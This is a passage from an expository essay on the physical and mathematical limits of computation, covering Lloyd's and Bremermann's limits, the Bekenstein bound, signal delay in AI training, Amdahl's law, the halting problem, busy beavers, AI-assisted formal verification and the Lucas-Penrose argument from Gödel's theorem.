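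Jordan concludes that a speed limit needs further assumptions, such as a maximum density of parts and a maximum signal speed. Ordinary matter satisfies both, so a computer made of it has a finite maximum speed. Light takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to cross the 0.2 nanometres between neighbouring atoms. If each of the 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram performed one operation in that time, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴³ operations a second, a thousand times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter.

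Another gap is that the Margolus–Levitin bound doesn't simply carry over to systems whose controls change over time, as they do in most real computers (*Tight lower bounds on the time it takes*, 2023). Nelson and Barnes (2026), in *How fast can a quantum gate be?*, fill much of this gap. They assume only a cap W on the difference between the system's highest and lowest energies, and derive the exact minimum time for any gate. A NOT gate takes at least h/(2W), and so does the three-bit Toffoli gate, from which engineers can build any ordinary logic circuit. The minimum for some other gates is half or one and a half times as long, so counting operations as if they all took the same time is a reasonable approximation.

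Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argue for a lower ceiling. They expect gravity to make every clock slightly inaccurate, which would cause errors and cut Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ to about 10⁴⁷. Their argument depends on unsettled ideas about quantum gravity. The lower ceiling does not change the figure of 10⁴⁰ for ordinary matter, provided the computer works in parallel.

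### How much can a kilogram store?

Lloyd's hot computer could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. The general limit is much higher. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E holds at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to both the radius and the energy. His motive was to protect the second law of thermodynamics, since dropping an object with more entropy than this into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

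Only black holes are known to reach the limit on how much information a region of space can hold. A one-kilogram black hole would be far smaller than a proton, hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A kilogram of one-terabyte memory cards, at a quarter of a gram each, holds almost as much, 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits. At one bit per atom, a kilogram of matter would hold about 300 million times as much as the cards.

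The Bekenstein bound is false as first stated, or at least under many readings. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, gives counterexamples for several definitions of radius, energy and entropy. In one, a region is almost certainly empty but has a small probability q of containing some energy. As q shrinks, the average energy falls in proportion to q, while the entropy falls more slowly and eventually exceeds the bound. In the case Page works out, the violation occurs only where the bound allows less than 0.0002 of a bit, which is too little to help in designing a memory. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, replies to other counterexamples and restricts the bound to complete systems with weak gravity. Horacio Casini has since proved a version that counts only the entropy a region has beyond that of empty space.

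*What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) tests whether the bound limits communication. In the paper's model, the bound holds for ordinary bits and quantum bits. "Zero-bits", a weaker resource useful for tasks such as identifying quantum states, can exceed it unless the sender, like the receiver, is limited in size and energy.

### How far away are these limits?

An H100 weighs very roughly a kilogram with its board and heat sink. Lloyd's figure is 5 × 10³⁵ times the chip's 10¹⁵ operations a second. Genewein and colleagues report that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If speed per kilogram grew at the same rate, reaching Lloyd's figure would take about 200 years.

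| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Years away at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present AI hardware | 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ | 142 |
| Radiation, with imperfect clocks (Gambini and colleagues) | 10⁴⁷ | 182 |
| Anything, by Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 200 |
| Radiation (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 203 |

The comparison is crude, but this matters little. Counting only the mass of the H100's silicon, about 1.5 grams, brings the limit 16 years closer, and counting each arithmetic operation as a thousand logical ones brings it another 17 years closer. Lloyd estimated that it would take 250 years to get from the laptops of 2000 to the limit, but he thought it highly unlikely that such growth would last.

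Heat will stop progress much sooner, probably in the 2040s for conventional chips. A machine that performed 10⁴⁰ operations a second, each erasing one bit at room temperature, would release 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would have to compute almost entirely without erasing bits.

### Trying every key

Bremermann's limit does matter for one kind of task, exhaustive search through exponentially many possibilities. Breaking encryption is the standard example. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key of n bits, and anyone without the key can try all 2ⁿ possible keys.

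Suppose a computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, runs at Bremermann's limit. It would process 8.1 × 10⁷⁴ bits a second. Suppose too that testing a key takes only one bit of processing, though a real test would take far more.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ seconds |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 2.4 minutes |
| 512 bits | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 5 × 10⁷¹ years |

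A machine with the mass of the Earth instead of one kilogram could search keys only 82 bits longer in the same time. Real hardware can search only much shorter keys. A million H100s, each testing 10¹⁵ keys a second, would need 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key. These limits don't protect a cipher with a flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the keys.

Bremermann calculated that an Earth-sized computer could have processed about 10⁹³ bits since the planet formed, far fewer than the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves in chess. He concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties then facing pattern recognition and theorem proving. He spent the second half of his paper looking for better search methods, including one modelled on sexual reproduction. He was right about speed, but overcoming those difficulties turned out not to require exhaustive search. Chess programs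 beat every human player after examining a minute fraction of the possible games. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time. The hardware used for the proof was some 35 orders of magnitude below Bremermann's limit.

### The speed of light

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and about a third slower in optical fibre. An H100 runs through roughly 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, so a signal in fibre covers only about 11 centimetres per cycle.

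| Distance | One-way delay at light speed | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm, in vacuum) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 |
| Across a data centre (500 m of fibre) | 2.5 microseconds | 4,500 |
| Between two sites (1,000 km of fibre) | 5 milliseconds | 9 million |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km of fibre) | 100 milliseconds | 180 million |

Signals on a chip take longer than the table suggests, because the resistance of thin wires slows them down. Making a machine smaller shortens the delays, but only up to a point. Woody Bledsoe calculated from Bremermann's conjecture that no computer made of matter at densities found on Earth could fetch data from memory in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Communication takes longer in larger machines, because a thousand times as many parts, packed equally tightly, are on average ten times as far apart.

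Signal delay limits brains even more than computers. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 300 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so a computer that wide could have no more internal delay than a brain.

Delay is harder to hide when training a neural network. In each training step, the chips process a batch of examples, combine their results and adjust the model's parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted values. If engineers divide each layer of the model among many chips, the chips also have to exchange data several times per layer. A model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer needs 400 exchanges per step, one after another. Light delay then adds a millisecond to each step inside a data centre, but two seconds between sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Steps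 in large training runs typically last seconds, so only the delay between distant sites is significant.

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated where such delays, together with limited network capacity, would stop training runs from growing. They expected chips in a three-month run to spend much more time waiting above about 10²⁸ operations, and they judged such a run infeasible above about 10³¹. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues report, they will go from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁸ in a little over three years and to 10³¹ in about eight.

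A rough calculation shows why a training run of 10³¹ operations is difficult. By common rules of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, and a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The run would therefore train a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters on 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, it would take almost 100 million steps. To finish in three months, each step could last only 80 milliseconds, which is less time than a signal needs to travel halfway round the Earth.

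Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but past a certain size the model gains little from them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledged that better use of large batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could allow much bigger runs. Chips can also communicate less often. With a method called DiLoCo, groups of chips train separate copies of a model for many steps before combining them. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Zachary Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that a well-tuned version improved with model size faster than ordinary training did, and that it worked best with larger batches. The models it tested were far smaller than the largest in use, so the result is encouraging but doesn't settle what happens at 10³¹ operations. Physics sets the 100 milliseconds, but the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph described depends on how the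 model is trained.

### Amdahl's law

Adding machines helps only with work that they can do at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severe this restriction is. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N machines share the rest equally, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one machine, and five of those hours go to steps that must run one after another. A thousand machines finish it in about 5.1 hours, roughly 20 times faster, and a million machines still need just over five hours. With any number of machines, the speedup never exceeds 1/s, where s is the fraction of the original time spent on sequential steps (here 0.05, for a limit of 20).

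In the extreme case of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, each bit can flip about ten billion times while light crosses the machine. If one step in ten billion has to wait for a signal from the far side, the computation takes twice as long.

John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, while people usually buy bigger machines to do bigger jobs. If the five sequential hours stay the same but the parallel work grows to 95,000 hours, a thousand machines finish in 100 hours, 950 times faster than one. Training has grown in much the same way, with larger models and larger batches providing parallel work for additional chips.

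The law also applies to research, where some experiments can't be designed until earlier ones have finished. If such a chain makes up a tenth of a year-long project, a million researchers working in parallel, whether people or AIs, still need at least five weeks. AI researchers that thought faster could shorten the sequential reasoning, but not the time a cell culture takes to grow. They might also find a shorter chain of experiments, and Amdahl's formula doesn't limit how much shorter, because it takes s as given.

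## Does the halting problem limit what an AI can work out?

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Energy, speed and signal delay limit how much a machine can compute in a given time, but Turing's result would hold even for a machine with unlimited time, energy and memory. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, and the standard example is Turing's question, known as the halting problem.

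### Turing's proof

The proof supposes that a perfect checker exists and uses it to build a program that the checker gets wrong.

1. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take the text of another, or its own text, as input.
2. Suppose someone has written a checker H. Given any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
3. Build a program D that takes the text of any program P as its input. D uses H to find out what P does when P receives its own text. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
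4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D halts, D loops forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

Mathematicians call this method diagonalisation because it uses the diagonal of a table. The table has a row for every program and a column for the text of every program, and each cell records what happens when that row's program receives that column's text.

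| | Text of P₁ | Text of P₂ | Text of P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| P₂ | halts | **halts** | runs forever |
| P₃ | runs forever | halts | **runs forever** |

D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal. It differs from P₁ in the first column, from P₂ in the second, and so on, so D is nowhere in the list, even though the list contains every program. Georg Cantor used the same argument in 1891 to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Gödel used a related argument for his incompleteness theorem, and some recent proofs that language models must sometimes hallucinate also use Cantor's.

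The proof doesn't depend on how H works or how fast it runs, so it applies even if H is a neural network with a trillion parameters. Random choices don't help either. If a randomized checker always finished and had a better than even chance of being right about each program, an ordinary program could solve the halting problem by trying all the checker's possible random choices and taking the majority answer, but the proof shows that no program can solve it.

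### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1951 that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable, just as halting is. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, counting "no output, because it never stops" as one possibility. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property.

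The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program correctly adds any two numbers. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, they could apply the test to a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then adds the two numbers it received. If P halts on x, the new program is a correct adder. If P runs forever, the new program never adds anything. The test for adders would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties.

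Rice's theorem does not cover a program's text or its running time. A checker can count the lines in a program, or run it for a million steps and see whether it has stopped.

### What the theorem leaves open

Turing's proof works only against a checker that always answers, is always right and accepts every program. Several weaker kinds of checker are possible.

Anyone can find out whether a program halts within a billion steps by running it for a billion steps. In practice, this is often more useful to know than whether it ever halts, since a program that would halt after a trillion years is no better than one that never does. Without a time limit, running a program will confirm that it halts if it does, but if it hasn't halted yet, waiting longer may never show whether it will.

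A checker may also answer "don't know". The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that this permits a series of better and better checkers, each of which still fails on infinitely many programs. Turing's trick shows why. Take a checker C that is never wrong, and write a program that runs C on the program's own text, loops forever if C answers "halts", and stops otherwise. C can't answer "halts" or "runs forever" without being wrong, so it has to answer "don't know", and the program stops. A programmer can add this case to C by hand, but the improved checker fails on a new program built in the same way. The theorem guarantees that such failures exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are among programs that anyone wants to run.

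Whether a single program halts is never undecidable in the technical sense, because either the procedure that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer. How hard it is to find out which one is right depends on the program.

### Equations that encode programs

Hilbert's tenth problem, Penrose's favourite example, turned out to be the halting problem in another form. Matiyasevich proved this in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson on whole-number solutions to polynomial equations. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) explains that each program corresponds to an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. A method for deciding whether any given equation has a solution could therefore also be used to decide whether any given program halts.

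The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 is a practical example. Mathematicians had searched for an integer solution for decades, without knowing whether one existed, when Andrew Booker found one in 2019 with numbers 16 digits long. Had there been no solution, his search would have gone on forever without revealing that. An algorithm can determine whether any equation of degree two or less has an integer solution, but no algorithm does this for every equation of degree four.

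Zhang would like to use undecidable problems to build ciphers that no AI could break, but the same distinction applies. Zhang accepts that a particular cipher is not secure just because no general solver can exist. A cipher's secret key has a fixed length, so an attacker can in principle find it by trying every key.

### Real computers have finite memory

Turing's machine has an endless tape, but real computers have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it receives no new input and uses no random numbers, each state determines the next. Within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, and if it returns, it repeats the same cycle forever. So halting is decidable for every real computer, at least by a larger one. The larger computer doesn't have to store all the states. It can run two copies of the program, one twice as fast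 as the other, and if both are ever in the same state after starting, the program is in a loop.

This helps very little, because the number of steps is so large. With 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, a program has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. The Earth-sized computer running at Bremermann's limit would take 80 million years to go through them, even if each state took only one bit of processing. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states is about 40 billion digits long.

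Reasoning about a program can be far quicker than running it. Suppose a program sets a 300-bit counter to zero, adds one repeatedly and stops when the counter is full. Nobody could ever run it to the end, but anyone who understands counting can see that it halts. The halting theorem doesn't apply to machines with finite memory, but that doesn't make hard programs any easier to analyze, so the practical question is how often such shortcuts exist.

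### How small can a difficult program be?

A Turing machine's table of rules is divided into states, each with one rule for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with n states can take before halting, if its tape starts with all zeros. The largest number of steps, ignoring machines that never halt, is called the busy beaver function, BB(n), and no algorithm can compute it for every n. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts on such a tape by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that never stops.

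| States | BB(n) | Year proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 2024 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 | open |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989. A modern computer runs all its 47 million steps in under a second. The hard part, proving that any five-state machine that runs longer never stops, took another 35 years. About 17 trillion five-state machines are possible, but many differ only in ways that don't matter. The bbchallenge Collaboration settled the remaining 181,385,789 in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), using Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a proof. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, a programming language also used to check proofs, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). Translating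 the proofs for two especially difficult machines took until later that month.

For six states, the numbers are too large for ordinary notation. The expression 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10 to the power 10¹⁰, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The June 2025 record in the table is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens. The height of that second tower is a third tower, about eight tens high. Even the much smaller 2022 bound has too many digits to write out with one on every atom in the universe, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

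According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 six-state machines remained on the main list of undecided cases as of 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. AI has helped with a substantial share of the recent progress. One of the hardest cases is Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to a simple sequence that starts at 8, with each number one and a half times the last, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never halt. But nobody has found a proof, and the value of BB(6) can't be determined without one.

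So the difficulty begins with a six-state machine, which has only twelve rules. Standard mathematics can't settle whether some somewhat larger machines halt. Nearly all of mathematics can rest on the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. A Turing machine can therefore go through every possible ZF proof in turn and halt if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is free of contradictions, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem ZF can't prove that it does.

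*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle, which had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states. Between 11 and 21 October 2026 the record fell four more times, to 215 states, and ChatGPT and Claude contributed to most of those improvements, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The rules of the 215-state machine take up about half a kilobyte. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states would be enough.

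A 192-state machine followed in November, but it searches for contradictions in a different system, the philosopher W. V. Quine's New Foundations. In a post, theHigherGeometer (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with the informal idea behind the supporting proof and Claude with turning it into Lean.

The 215-state machine shows a limit on what ZF can prove. Someone who accepts stronger axioms can prove that the machine never halts, and most mathematicians believe that it doesn't. The same limit applies to any mathematician, human or AI, who accepts only proofs from ZF.

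### Proving things about real programs

People mostly write programs that they expect to finish, and the programs usually finish for a simple reason. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers keeps replacing the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller. The remainders shrink each time and can't fall below zero, so the method has to stop. In 1949 Turing recommended this kind of argument, suggesting that a programmer name a quantity that keeps decreasing and a checker confirm that it does.

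Software can now find such quantities automatically. In the 2000s, Byron Cook and colleagues at Microsoft built Terminator, a tool that checked Windows device drivers for endless loops, which can freeze a computer. Rocq goes further and accepts a definition only if it can confirm that the computation ends. This rules out some programs that do halt, but mathematicians have written enormous proofs under this restriction.

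Proofs that a program behaves correctly used to be rare because they took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a translator from the programming language C to machine code, as one of the first big successes, in 2005. The core of the operating system seL4 has only 8,700 lines of C, but proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that most companies could not afford that.

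AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the small test programs that pass those inputs to a library, and establish that these programs exit normally without crashing or misusing memory. A program that exits normally has halted, so the proofs also show that these programs halt.

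Rice's theorem makes it undecidable in general whether a program computes the right output, but this can still be proved for particular programs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq to check, or roughly 33 lines for every machine instruction in a typical program. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows the published standard.

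OSS-Fuzz covers around a thousand projects, so 123 libraries are a minority, and the rest may be harder. It also seems that no single method is enough. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* explains that the foundation's volunteers, who are verifying the standard library of the programming language Rust, combine four tools because none can handle all of the code. Tools that work well on simple code struggle with data structures full of pointers (references from one place in memory to another). Turing's theorem would lead one to expect roughly this, but the verification work has continued.

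A more immediate problem is knowing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes describing the program and its intended behaviour correctly. Claude's proofs assume a simplified model of the computer that leaves out faulty hardware and programs that do several things at once. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. When the team ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python, the results differed for about 850 of them (0.05%). OpenNET describes these as known edge cases. No proof could have revealed them, because the formal description itself differed from standard Python.

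### Does the theorem refute superintelligence?

In September 2026 several news sites claimed that the halting problem limits what an AI can work out. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026) credits the argument to the French site Futura. According to this argument, any artificial general intelligence would be a computing system, so the halting problem applies to it and some problems will always be beyond it. The article concludes that this disproves the idea that self-improving machines will one day solve every problem, which it attributes to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil.

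The halting theorem refutes the claim that machines will solve every problem. But a superhuman machine only has to outperform people, and the theorem doesn't set a level of ability that machines can't exceed. Turing's proof is consistent with a checker that settles 1% of the programs people care about, and even with one that settles all of them.

One doesn't always have to run a program to know whether it stops. Researchers have proved that the six-state record machine halts, even though no computer could ever run it to the end. This counts against the article's other claim, that an AI can't guarantee that an arbitrary task has a solution without carrying out the whole computation. And if a program runs forever, carrying out the computation would never give the answer.

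The theorem also applies to people who follow a definite method, because they are carrying out an algorithm, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt. People could escape this limit only if human insight does something that no algorithm can. Penrose believes it does, but he argues for this from Gödel's theorem, and work on busy beavers has shown no sign of it. After more than sixty years, people have solved the busy beaver problem only up to five states, with a great deal of help from computers, and neither people nor machines have determined whether Antihydra halts.

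InternetUA's article also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no AI could fully guarantee another AI's safety. This is a version of the common argument that no general test can certify that a program is harmless.

*What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that a machine trying to improve itself only has to analyse the programs it is considering. The theorem would matter more if the machine had to analyse every possible program. If it can't work out what one design will do, it can try another. Human engineers already avoid code that is too tangled to check, and a machine writing its own successor would have even more freedom to choose a design that it can prove things about.

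## Does Gödel's theorem put human mathematicians beyond machines?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some questions about whole numbers unanswered. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that this limit applies to machines but not to people, because for any given machine, people can answer one of these questions that the machine can't. He concluded that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose has defended a version of this argument since 1989.

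### The two theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves one or the other. Gödel's first theorem, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent.
- An algorithm can list F's axioms.
- F can do elementary arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.

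Every such system is incomplete. The second theorem needs slightly more arithmetic, and it shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless. A system whose axioms are all the truths of arithmetic is also complete, but no algorithm can list those axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so are Euclidean geometry and the basic algebra of the real numbers. An algorithm can, in principle, answer every question that can be stated in the formal language of one of these theories.

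The halting theorem gives a quick proof of nearly the same result. If F never proved a falsehood and could settle, for every program, whether it halts, a program could solve the halting problem by going through F's proofs one by one until it found the answer. No program can do that, so if F never proves a falsehood, it must leave the question unsettled for some program. Gödel's own proof also produces a specific unprovable sentence.

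1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. "Number m codes a proof of formula n" is then a claim about whole numbers, and F can check it by calculation for any particular m and n.
2. Use diagonalisation to build a sentence G that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G in F.
3. Suppose F proves G. Some number then codes that proof, F can confirm this by calculation, and so F also proves that G is false. F is inconsistent.
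4. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G. Since G is true exactly when it has no proof in F, G is true.
5. If F proved that G is false, it would be asserting that some number codes a proof of G, although every particular number fails the check. Gödel had to assume that F doesn't go wrong in this way. Rosser used a more complicated sentence for which consistency is enough.

Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that steps 3 and 4 are simple enough to carry out within F. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which step 4 rules out. This gives the second theorem, that if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

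Gödel's theorem shows that a sentence G cannot be proved in a particular formal system F. People often misread it as showing that some truths cannot be proved by anyone. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line, though the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows.

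1. A machine follows a finite set of rules, so the mathematical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, F can't prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't. The same goes for any other machine, and therefore no machine is a complete model of a human mind.

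Even if every step of Lucas's argument is right, a computer could still outperform all human mathematicians at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many ways, and he called the question that defeats them "niggling, even trivial", but a single difference would be enough to show that minds and machines are not the same.

Penrose goes further. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues that mathematical understanding depends on conscious insight, and that this insight depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. He looks to a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity to explain them.

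### Must a person know that the system is consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that premise 3 leaves out a condition. Gödel's reasoning establishes "if F is consistent, then G", which F can also prove. To assert G without that condition, a person also has to know that F is consistent. This may be easy for a short list of familiar axioms, but it would be much harder for a system that captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove.

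Experts have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic in 1893 that he took to be principles of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas acknowledged that people are inconsistent, but argued that their inconsistencies are mistakes, which they withdraw when someone points them out, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove every statement. But a machine can withdraw mistakes too. Turing had argued in 1947 that theorems of this kind apply only to a machine that never errs, and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible. A language model makes false statements and corrects some of them. The full list of its assertions is inconsistent, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to that list, just as it doesn't apply to everything a mathematician has ever said.

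In 1950 Turing made a different objection, that outdoing one machine is a petty triumph when another machine could answer the question. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks minds are machines has to name a single machine and stick to it. He also considered a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel sentences as axioms. A rule generates the whole series of these sentences, and the system with that rule has a Gödel sentence too.

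Lucas is right about the machine, but the person faces the same difficulty. To keep extending a system past any infinite series of additions, a person needs a finite description of each new stage and must recognise which descriptions are legitimate. The logician Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that some path through extensions of a similar kind reaches every truth of arithmetic. No algorithm can pick out such a path, and nobody has shown that people can.

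In 1967, Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person can't be a particular machine, know which machine it is, and also know that everything it proves is true. This seems to be the most that follows from Lucas's premises. A person could still be a machine whose program nobody knows.

### Penrose's answers

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but his argument concerns what they can establish beyond doubt after checking and correction. He thinks the mathematical community's standards for this are sound. He finds Benacerraf's unknown program implausible because mathematicians don't defer to rules they can't understand, and insist on breaking proofs into obvious steps. He also doubts that natural selection would have produced a hidden and extremely sophisticated program for abstract mathematics, since such mathematics was of no use to our ancestors.

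The point about obvious steps rests on confusing a program with its output. A program can be too complicated for anyone to survey and still write proofs in which every step is easy to check. For example, when Claude writes a proof in Lean, a small program can check each line, even though nobody can work out a mathematical method from the numbers inside the model.

In 1994 Penrose added a second argument, meant to work even if nobody has examined F and found it consistent. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes its steps, outlined below, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

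1. Suppose that the formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F together with the assumption that I am F. On that assumption F′ is sound as well.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But whatever I can work out from the assumption that I am F, F′ can prove, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

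In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers considers this argument much more interesting than the first, but he thinks its mistake is assuming that we can know our own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction even for a mind that isn't a machine. Suppose a sentence K is true exactly when I never establish K beyond doubt. If I established K, it would be false, so my reasoning would be unsound. If I know that my reasoning is sound, I can therefore conclude that K is true. But then I have established K beyond doubt, which makes it false.

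This reasoning doesn't refer to formal systems or computers, so a mind running on Penrose's new physics would fall into the same contradiction if it were certain of its own soundness. Penrose replied that he needs this certainty only for statements that a particular computation never ends. The logicians Per Lindström and Stewart Shapiro later concluded that the new argument still fails.

### Gödel's own conclusion

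Gödel gave his view in a lecture on 26 December 1951, which was not published until 1995. Suppose that some machine could prove exactly the statements about whole numbers that human mathematicians could ever prove, given unlimited time. If the machine is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so people can't either. Its consistency amounts to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions, and that claim would be true even though no human could ever prove it.

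Gödel therefore concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about equations that no person could ever solve, or both. He believed the first, since he was confident that people could use reason to answer any question they could clearly pose, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. In later conversations with the logician Hao Wang, he allowed that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might discover it, though they could never prove that it was equal.

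Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from the theorem if the idea of everything people could ever prove makes sense. That idea is a large idealisation, because real mathematicians have limited lifespans and could no more finish a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps than prove an unprovable sentence.

### Which questions turn out to be unprovable?

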